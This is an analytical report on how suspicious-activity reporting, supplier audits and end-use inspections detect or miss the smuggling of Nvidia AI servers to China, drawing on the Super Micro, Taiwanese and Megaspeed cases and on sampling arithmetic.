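According to FinCEN, financial institutions filed 333 reports that used the Russian search term between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023. Banks and other depository institutions filed 96 per cent of them. All the reports together covered almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, but that total includes attempted payments and amendments to earlier reports, so it overstates the money that moved.

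A bank can notice signs of possible diversion without seeing the goods. In one reported case, a US manufacturer of parts for fluid transfer systems had received payments from Russia until October 2022. After that, a company in Central Asia began paying it for purchases. The new payer could have been an unrelated customer, but the timing gave the bank a reason to report it.

According to FinCEN, such reports started new investigations, strengthened existing ones, and led to seizures and additions to the Entity List. But FinCEN did not publish how many of the 333 had any of these results, so nobody outside government can calculate a success rate. It also gave no comparable figures for the global term, which would cover AI chips.

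American institutions file about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports a year, so the 333 reports were roughly one in 14,000. The search term made them easy to find. The number may be small because banks recognised little of the Russian trade or because they reported it without using the term.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that one computer order in 1,000 is diverted, and that a test flags 90 per cent of diverted orders and 5 per cent of honest ones. These figures are invented. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are diverted and 99,900 are honest:

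- Diverted orders flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Honest orders flagged: 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995
- Share of flagged orders that are diverted: 90 ÷ 5,085 = 1.8 per cent

Fewer than two in 100 flagged orders are bad. A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that an honest order that sets off the first is no more likely than other honest orders to set off the second, and the same holds among diverted orders. If every signal has the same accuracy and the bank investigates only orders that set off all of them, the results are:

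| Signals required | Diverted orders flagged | Honest orders flagged | Share of flagged orders that are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8 per cent |
| Two | 81 | 250 | 24 per cent |
| Three | 73 | 12 | 85 per cent |

The price of fewer false alarms is that more diverted orders get through, 19 with two signals instead of ten with one.

Real signals are rarely independent. A new company is more likely to lack a website, have few employees and receive payments that look large for its size. Suppose half of the 4,995 honest orders also set off the second signal, because both signals tend to pick out new companies. About 2,500 honest orders would then be flagged by both signals, and only 3 per cent of the orders flagged by both would be bad. A better second signal would come from a different kind of record. If the payer is not the recipient, evidence that the delivery address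 has too little electricity for the servers would add much more than a missing website.

Choosing which orders to test also matters. Suppose a server maker tests only AI server sales to new customers in transit countries, and one in 50 of these is diverted. The original test would then flag 180 diverted orders and 490 honest ones in every 10,000, so 27 per cent of the flagged orders would be diverted. A bank that monitors all trade has a much harder job. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Notice on SAR Filings for Evasion* (2023) concluded from the November 2023 notice that many customers in international trade should face some extra checks. For AI chips, starting with the much smaller group of companies that sell or finance servers would make more sense.

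A false alarm may also be cheap. If each of the 5,085 flagged orders leads to a $100 phone call, the calls cost $508,500, or $5,650 for each diverted order flagged. That is far less than the value of Earthmade's alleged $7.6 million order. Closing every flagged customer's account would be much harder to justify, because the customers behind the 4,995 legitimate orders would lose their accounts too.

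### How well anti-money-laundering reporting works

The clearest figures on American alerts come from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of the reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports further.

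Part of the reason is that a bank has more to fear from missing a crime than from reporting an innocent customer. In the economist Előd Takáts's model (*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, 2011), higher fines for failing to report make banks report more, including transactions they barely suspect, a practice bankers call defensive filing. Investigators can't tell the serious reports from the rest, so beyond some point higher fines lead them to identify fewer criminals.

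Defenders of the system dispute what the 4 per cent measures. An investigator who finds a useful report in FinCEN's database does not need to call the bank, so the bank may never learn that the report helped. A report may also become useful years later, when the same name appears in another case. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies and estimated in 2020 that 72 per cent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service have found bank filings related to the main suspect in more than four fifths of the cases they recommend for prosecution.

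These replies are convincing evidence that the reports help investigators who already have a name, but weaker evidence that the reports reveal unknown criminals. The tax figure includes routine reports of large cash transactions, and the existence of a filing about a suspect doesn't show that the filing started the case. Both pieces of evidence are also consistent with most individual reports being useless. This suggests that, for chip diversion, bank reports would be most valuable after something else, such as a failed end-use check, had raised suspicion about a company.

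Weak monitoring is also a problem. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving $18.3 trillion of transactions outside its automated monitoring over six years. Cutting the number of reports would not by itself improve monitoring at such a bank. FinCEN and the banking regulators have instead tried to reduce the least useful work. In October 2025, they told banks they did not have to document every decision not to file a report.

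Some banks respond to the risk by dropping whole groups of customers, which regulators call de-risking. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80 per cent of banks along the border with Mexico had limited or refused accounts for categories of customers they considered risky. The number of correspondent relationships worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The Treasury's 2023 study of de-risking found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions, which suggests that anti-money-laundering rules are only part of the cause. But the cost of checking a customer affects whether the account is profitable, so the two explanations overlap.

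A bank might drop a small, honest exporter of servers to Malaysia because the exporter's fees may not cover the cost of investigating alerts on its account. If many banks dropped such customers, smugglers would have to look for less careful banks, and investigators could lose the records that careful banks keep. Law enforcement agencies can ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open so that they can watch it, though the bank may refuse.

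Investigators can also send specific names to banks instead of waiting for reports. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, FinCEN can ask thousands of financial institutions whether they hold accounts or have recently handled transactions for a person or company suspected of significant money laundering. The search can find a front company's accounts at banks that never considered its payments suspicious. Investigators can then use the account records and export declarations to compare who paid for the servers with who received them.

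## Why have inspections and supplier audits been fooled, and how could they be made harder to fool?

Payments and export papers can raise suspicions about a buyer, but someone has to visit to find out whether the buyer still has the servers. American officials make such visits, called end-use checks, to confirm that exported goods are where the paperwork says and with the right company. Suppliers also send their own auditors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers staged a warehouse of fake servers to fool both the officials and the auditors.

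### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

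The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order the servers as if they were for Company-1. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its site in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

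As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1 to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases that made it seem Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases.

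In August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China and that the auditors' count included non-working copies. According to KEYT, one auditor was allegedly "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. On 18 December, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers and then packing the dummies in Super Micro boxes. Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the officials were fooled.

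Sun later pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026), although EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November. The four counts include conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (*Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, China Economic Review, 2026). He must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask and, according to EconoTimes, is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

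The plea establishes Sun's guilt but not the others'. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Liaw's denial. Prosecutors say that Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the three had deceived the company. According to Gerut (2026), the company announced in August 2026 that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. An outside expert told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently failed to detect it. That criticism is a little harsh, because staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments. If the indictment is right, a bigger problem was that two senior salespeople could get those shipments restarted.

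### What the auditors could have asked

Even without opening a box, the auditors could have asked why so many servers were in a warehouse. If each of the 2,107 servers had eight chips, that made 16,856 chips. Renting them out at about $2 an hour each, a typical price for an H100 in 2025, could have brought in roughly $800,000 a day. A real cloud company might store servers while it waits for a grid connection, but it could show which data centre they were for.

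At 10 kilowatts each, the servers needed about 21 megawatts, not counting cooling. The auditors could have taken the address on each lease and asked the landlord and the electricity company whether the site could supply that much power. This would probably have exposed the false leases unless the landlord was also involved.

The count of 2,107 servers was also low for $2.5 billion of purchases. That sum would buy about 8,900 servers at $281,000 each, the price in the Earthmade order, or 5,000 at an assumed $500,000 each. The count was therefore only about 24% to 42% of the estimated total. Company-1 may have bought some of the remaining servers after the audit or kept some elsewhere, but an auditor with the full sales records could have asked to see them.

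### The Taiwanese case

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung announced charges on 24 August 2026 over 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Techzine's *Nvidia employee suspected of smuggling Supermicro servers* reports that eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and a ninth faces charges in a related embezzlement case. These remain allegations. According to PBS, Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities.

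Several of the accused worked for companies that should have prevented the diversion. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of a distributor. It also lists a project manager at Chief Telecom, the data centre company that was going to house the servers.

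The suppliers required a buyer to be on Nvidia's approved list, document the end user and agree not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site. Prosecutors say that the buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, got onto the list by undisclosed means. They allege that the defendants knew Chief Telecom didn't have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers, and that the Nvidia manager told his company the required verification was complete.

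A B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them needed about 1.8 megawatts. A phone call to Chief Telecom might not have revealed the problem, because its project manager is among the accused. Someone from another Nvidia office could have visited the site and asked for the contract with the electricity company, to see whether it covered that much power. It would help if that person's pay did not depend on the sale, since a salesperson who reports a bad site may lose a commission.

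According to prosecutors, 74 servers reached Chinese buyers, 50 of them through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. The three transactions covered two, 64 and 64 servers. If Super Micro had held back the last 64 until an independent visitor saw the first 66 running at Chief Telecom, it might have stopped the third transaction before eight more servers left.

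Supplier checks do sometimes work. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an order for 232 servers, worth $61.8 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. In January 2024, the server maker, which CRN identifies as Super Micro, raised concerns because the emails about the order included a company based in China but not the Thai company. Employees of the chip manufacturer, probably Nvidia, were also suspicious. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment. These allegations, which are separate from those against Liaw, suggest that reading emails carefully before a sale can be more effective than an audit afterward.

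### How an end-use check works

BIS makes two kinds of visit. It carries out a pre-licence check before deciding on an application, to establish that the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. It carries out a post-shipment verification after delivery, the kind of visit the Commerce Department was preparing in December 2025.

For a post-shipment verification, officials choose a shipment, get its export records and contact the recipient, often through the host government. An export control officer from an American embassy or a team from the United States then visits, compares the goods with the model and serial numbers in the records, and asks who uses the goods and for what. If officials cannot confirm the facts, BIS may put the recipient on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to that recipient harder. BIS may put the recipient on the Entity List if it finds evidence of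 diversion.

Such visits work well against crude lies. In the ALX case, an export control officer allegedly found that the named customer didn't exist at its address. A buyer with a warehouse and realistic dummies is much harder to expose.

American inspectors have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government to allow the visit and the company to let them in. Arranging this gives the company notice. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges visits and sends its own officials along. Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. The policy discourages endless delay, but a company could still easily move its servers within those 120 days.

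A visit also covers only one day. A company can show an inspector 2,107 genuine servers on Monday and sell them on Tuesday. Random repeat visits reduce this risk. Suppose officials give each site a 10 per cent chance of a visit every month. The chance of at least one visit in a year is:

1 − 0.9¹² = 72 per cent

The site gets only 1.2 visits a year on average, but the company can never assume that it has had its last one.

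### How many servers an inspector needs to check

Inspectors can find out whether many servers are missing by checking a sample. Suppose a buyer should have 2,107 servers, but 105 of them, about 5 per cent, are gone. An inspector draws serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's sales records and asks to see those machines.

The chance that the first server is present is 2,002 ÷ 2,107, or about 95 per cent. If it is, the chance that the second is also present is 2,001 ÷ 2,106, and so on. Multiplying the first 58 of these fractions gives the chance that all 58 servers are present, which is just under 5 per cent. An inspector who checks 58 servers therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

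The number of servers an inspector must check depends much more on the share missing than on how many the warehouse holds. If 5 per cent of 20,000 servers are missing, 59 checks are enough. If only 1 per cent of the 2,107 servers are missing, the inspector needs 279 checks for the same confidence, and if only one server is missing, 2,002. Sampling therefore works well only for detecting large diversions. A missing server does not prove diversion, because it may be away for repair, but the company should then be able to produce the repair papers.

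The calculation works only if the inspector chooses the sample. A buyer that picks the 58 servers itself will pick ones it still has. The sample also has to be drawn from the manufacturer's list, because the buyer could leave diverted servers off its own.

### When a fake passes as genuine

Super Micro's auditors counted far more servers than any sample would require. But if the allegations are true, their count was no evidence that the real servers were there, because they counted every dummy as a server.

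The chance that one random check exposes a fake is the share of servers that are fake multiplied by the chance that the test detects a fake. The table shows the chance that 58 checks expose at least one fake.

| Chance that the test recognises a fake | 5 per cent are fake | All are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 95 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 77 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
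| 10 per cent | 25 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

The last column makes weak tests look better than they are, because it is calculated as if each fake had a separate chance of being recognised. Dummies from the same workshop will look alike, so an inspector who accepts the first one will probably accept the other 57.

A few thorough tests can reveal more than a complete count. If all the servers are dummies, switching on one is enough to expose the fraud. If half are dummies, a random sample of five has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. The test has to look for something hard to copy, because smugglers can afford good copies. In the Taiwanese case, the alleged proceeds were about $286,000 for each of the 74 servers.

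### Making the checks harder to fool

Switching on servers is the simplest way to expose dummies that don't work. The inspector chooses a boxed server, has it unpacked and connected, and runs a short program that uses all eight chips. This would have exposed the alleged dummies in both August and December. If a two-person team needs an hour per server, four teams could test 58 servers in about two working days. A warehouse may not have enough power to run several servers at full load, so the inspectors might need to bring a generator or take a few machines to a data centre.

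A working server could still be the wrong one, such as an older server with a new sticker. A cryptographic identity check can detect this. Nvidia's H100 and later data centre chips each contain a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector uses a certificate from Nvidia to confirm which chip signed. The key can't be moved to another machine the way a sticker can, and a recorded answer fails because the number is new each time.

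The signature proves that the right chip answered but not that it is in the room. A fake with an internet connection could forward the question to the real chip in China. The inspector should disconnect the machine from the network and plug in a laptop directly. Timing the reply can also give a rough limit on how far away the chip is.

Inspecting at short notice would have helped more in December than in August. By August, the conspirators had allegedly already made thousands of dummies, which they could have shown at any visit. In December they still had to change the stickers, so an inspector who arrived without warning might have found dummies with the wrong serial numbers. Inspectors could also keep the serial numbers they plan to check secret until they are inside the building.

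BIS could get such access by making consent to unannounced visits a condition of the licences it now requires for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The host government could still object, but the company would have agreed in advance. Suppliers can get access without a diplomatic arrangement by writing a right of entry into the sales contract and refusing further deliveries if the buyer breaks it.

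The choice of auditor may matter as much as the test. An auditor whom Chang and Company-1 did not choose, and who paid for his own hotel, would have had less reason to accept Sun's videos. The audit report should go to the board or an outside compliance monitor, and salespeople should not be able to lift a hold. In Taiwan, an independent auditor would have helped even more, because the alleged deception was a claim that someone had already done the checks. Powering up the servers would not have helped before the sale, because there were none on site.

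Remote video is cheap, but Sun's alleged use of it illustrates a risk, because whoever films the servers decides what the auditor sees. In a live walkthrough, the auditor can instead ask the person with the camera to turn around, open a particular box and switch on the server inside. That could have exposed the dummies, but a remote auditor still can't be sure where the camera is or whether someone has altered the picture, so video is best for extra checks between visits.

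### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans random samples with almost the same mathematics, but its inspectors do more than count containers, which can reveal that one is missing. They also measure the radiation from some containers, which can reveal that someone has replaced the contents. They send small samples from a few containers to a laboratory, which can detect the removal of a small part of the contents.

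AI servers need similar layers of checks, because a smuggler could remove four of a server's eight chips and leave a machine that still switches on. Inspectors could count all the boxes, check the cryptographic identity of every chip in 58 servers, and run a demanding program on a few.

The IAEA also uses seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. Under its Additional Protocol, an agreement that many countries have accepted, inspectors can generally demand access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site. No treaty gives anyone such rights over AI chips, so for now those rights have to come from licences and contracts. Unlike uranium, each chip can identify itself, so a data centre could report the identities of its chips daily instead of waiting for a visit.

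The IAEA created the Additional Protocol after discovering in 1991 that Iraq had passed inspections of its declared nuclear material while running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. Similarly, a company might pass every test on the AI servers it declares while diverting others it bought through an affiliate. To find those servers, inspectors have to compare what they see with every supplier's sales records and every affiliate's import records.

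## What does the Megaspeed case show about finding diversion?

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from working data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, whereas Janford and Hao Global had no obvious place to run a server. American, Singaporean and Nvidia inspectors have all visited the company. Two years after the US investigation began, it is still not publicly known whether Megaspeed sent any chips to China. The company denies doing so, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by early December 2026.

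Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming group, according to Tom's Hardware, and took its present form in 2023. Within three years it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Thairath Online. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to total Megaspeed's imports to November 2025. Crypto News Navigator puts that total at at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 chips. The New York Times later reported that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). Both figures cover everything the buyers acquired, so neither is an estimate of diverted chips.

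### The investigation

*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (US Department of Justice, 2026) gives the official dates up to June 2025. *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds an earlier request for records. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's findings on later imports.

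| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after its own monitoring finds suspicious activity |
| Late 2024 | US authorities seek records about Megaspeed, according to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
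| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore officers make an end-use check and interview Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in the criminal investigation |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg |

The statement alleges no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. But the two departments were describing their own investigation, so the statement is not an independent finding about how officials behaved.

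The statement also leaves out what the inspectors found in June 2025. In December 2025 Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found "no evidence of any violations", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The Malaysian ministry has since said that it never cleared the company. The American check led to a criminal investigation, which does not prove an offence but is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's account.

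### A Chinese gaming group's former subsidiary

Singapore's public company register shows former names, so a supplier could have found the link to 7Road before its first sale and asked who had bought the business. The supplier could also have asked where the money for the chips came from. A company under three years old that buys $4.6 billion of hardware needs a rich owner, large loans or a customer who pays in advance, and any of these would normally involve a contract that a supplier or bank could ask to see.

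Megaspeed's ownership could determine whether the sales were lawful. If it still had a Chinese ultimate parent, its suppliers may have needed licences under the headquarters requirement even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. In September 2026, C4ADS reported that Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners may have ties to China, which is a weaker claim than saying it has a Chinese parent. The headquarters requirement concerns parent companies, so it may not cover a Singapore company that a Chinese citizen owns directly.

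Singapore's police learned more about who controlled Megaspeed than a supplier could have. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the government said that Alice Huang had been chief executive, chairwoman and one of the key controllers. Police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They did not find enough evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

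Around August 2026, Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed, according to a person Bloomberg described as familiar with the call. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

### More chips than inspectors saw

Each supplier could see its own sales to Megaspeed growing, while customs officers and anyone who bought the trade data could see the total. The Commerce Department became suspicious in 2024, although it has not said what activity its monitoring detected. Fast growth alone is weak evidence of diversion, because several honest cloud companies also went from buying almost no chips to buying billions of dollars' worth in those years.

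A better test is whether the buyer has enough data centre capacity to run the chips. Running 136,000 chips takes 170 to 240 megawatts, not counting cooling, if power use per chip matches that of an H100 or B300 server. Bloomberg found a gap between Megaspeed's declared data centre capacity and its imports, according to Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg could make this comparison for a single company because the customs records named the importer, which mirror statistics do not.

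More than half of the imported hardware belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Even if "more than half" refers to the money rather than the number of chips, it means at least $2.3 billion of Blackwell hardware, or about 51,000 chips at $45,000 each, roughly the price in the November shipment. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centres.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. It declined to say whether the warehouse totals matched the number outstanding. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later told senators that some equipment stayed in boxes before deployment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

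This is plausible in Malaysia, where a new data centre may have to wait for a grid connection, but leaving chips idle is expensive. At $2 an hour each, 50,000 idle chips would forgo $2.4 million in rent a day, or about $440 million in six months. Most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its findings. An investigator could have asked which data centre was late and why Megaspeed kept importing more chips.

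Sources also differ on what the figure of 50,000 missing chips measures. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and Bloomberg found it 50,000 short. Epoch AI instead describes a gap between Megaspeed's imports and the chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. A short sales count would mean that Nvidia had lost track of who was buying its products, and a short site count would mean that the chips were somewhere Nvidia had not looked, but neither would show that the chips went to China.

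Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy. The machines might have been there under the name of an affiliate or customer. A site visit with a list of serial numbers could show whether they were.

Megaspeed has announced that it hired an American law firm to count its Nvidia chips and show that it had followed export rules, the Thai news site Posttoday reported in November 2026. The company is also conducting an internal investigation, according to the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

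A gap this large should be easy to find. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips are missing, 37 per cent are gone, and the chance that ten chips chosen at random are all present is:

0.63¹⁰ = about 1 per cent

Checking ten serial numbers would therefore give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. But the law firm would have to draw the numbers from suppliers' records, check each chip's cryptographic identity and allow for any chips that Megaspeed had lawfully resold. If the firm counts only the chips Megaspeed shows it, its inspection will be little better than the audits in the Super Micro case.

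### Nvidia stops selling, but the chips keep coming

Nvidia says its June 2025 ban on supplying Megaspeed remains in force, although the Commerce Department has since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. But Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg.

Old stock is an unlikely explanation. The first GB300 systems reached customers only in July 2025, so nearly all of these chips must have left Nvidia after the ban. A server maker may have been filling an earlier order from Megaspeed, or Nvidia may not have known whom the server maker was supplying.

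Megaspeed had other ways to buy chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the New York Times investigation that first drew wide attention to the company, in October 2025, also covered its subsidiary Speedmatrix and Aivres Systems, a Californian server company. Aivres is an arm of Inspur, a large Chinese technology group that the United States put on the Entity List in March 2023. That listing did not automatically stop Aivres from buying chips, because Aivres is an American company. Its sales to Megaspeed could also have been lawful if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and kept the chips.

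A chip designer that wants to keep its chips from a customer has to tell every server maker and distributor not to supply that customer, name the customer's affiliates, and keep supplying only the companies that comply. Even then, it relies on those companies to give up sales. One month's imports were worth $787 million, so a supplier that ignored the warning could earn a great deal.

BIS has stronger powers. It can tell a company by letter that sales to a particular customer need a licence, though the letter binds only that company. It can also add the customer to the Entity List, which binds everyone. Nvidia says, however, that US officials told it that it did not have to stop supplying Megaspeed.

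Officials may have had good reasons to wait, since adding a company to the list alerts suspects to the investigation. If they kept watching Megaspeed and could trace the November shipment, they may have learned more than they would have from a ban. If nobody was tracking the shipment, officials lost the chance to account for 17,544 chips on arrival.

Nvidia also had information that other suppliers could have used. Huang told senators that Nvidia became concerned when it met resistance to examining some of Megaspeed's equipment. He could not confirm whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department at the time. That resistance would have been a better warning sign for a server maker with a new order from Megaspeed than anything on Megaspeed's website.

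### Chinese customers and chips that stay abroad

Even if every chip is in Malaysia, Chinese companies may be using them. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel at the research firm SemiAnalysis, names Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer. SemiAnalysis had followed the company's construction in Malaysia for some time but could not get access to test any of its cloud services. The lack of access is only a weak sign of trouble, since a company that rents nearly all its chips to one large customer has little reason to serve anyone else.

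Renting chips abroad to Chinese companies was generally lawful while Megaspeed was growing. Large rental orders from China could therefore explain its purchases without any smuggling, and a supplier who learned about Alibaba did not necessarily have reason to stop selling. The same orders could also hide smuggling. If a Chinese company wires $50 million to Megaspeed, the bank cannot tell from the transfer whether the money is rent or the price of servers bound for Shenzhen.

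Megaspeed's accounts could help to distinguish renting out chips from selling them. Rent usually arrives regularly for years and rises with the number of chips in use, while a sale brings in a large sum around the time of delivery. At $2 an hour per chip, 136,000 fully rented chips would earn about $2.4 billion a year. If 50,000 of them were not in use, Megaspeed could earn at most about $1.5 billion. Prices vary and no cloud company rents out every chip all the time, so the test would reveal only a large gap. Prosecutors, unlike Nvidia, can demand the bank records and rental contracts that the test requires.

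Under the remote-access control that BIS introduced in November 2026, the customer's identity alone can determine whether Megaspeed needs a licence. To distinguish lawful rentals from any breach in earlier years, investigators still have to establish who owned Megaspeed and where the hardware was.

### The dispute over how officials handled the case

The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, intervened (Stanciuc 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). According to Bloomberg, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of chip export controls, in late summer 2025 and asked whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang.

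The departments say the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June check. Both accounts could be true, because a regulator often steps back when prosecutors take the lead. If the handover came before Teter's call, the call cannot have caused it, but the departments did not date the handover in their joint statement. Commerce's case files should show when its agents stopped work and who told them to.

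Nvidia's explanations for the ban also differ. Jensen Huang told senators that it followed the resistance to inspection. Bloomberg's source said Teter told the White House that the reason was bad publicity around Alice Huang. In November 2025, five months after the ban, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A cautious company might keep a ban in place even after an inspection found nothing missing, but Nvidia has not published the inventory that would support its claim.

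The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas for information about both Megaspeed and the alleged Super Micro diversion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. A subpoena requires a company to provide evidence but does not mean that the company is a suspect.

### What Congress has asked

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By his Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, this had become "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second version.

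Huang's account of the ban also conflicts with his lawyer's. He told House leaders that he had learned of it "quite a bit later". Teter testified that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). The conflict matters because a seller's liability under export law often depends on what it knew or deliberately avoided learning. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". No court has made such a finding.

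Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia would continue to investigate Megaspeed and cooperate with the government. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls.

Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). A Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia (Gioino, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, 2026). Those letters could show whether officials saw no need for Nvidia to cut Megaspeed off, as the company claims.

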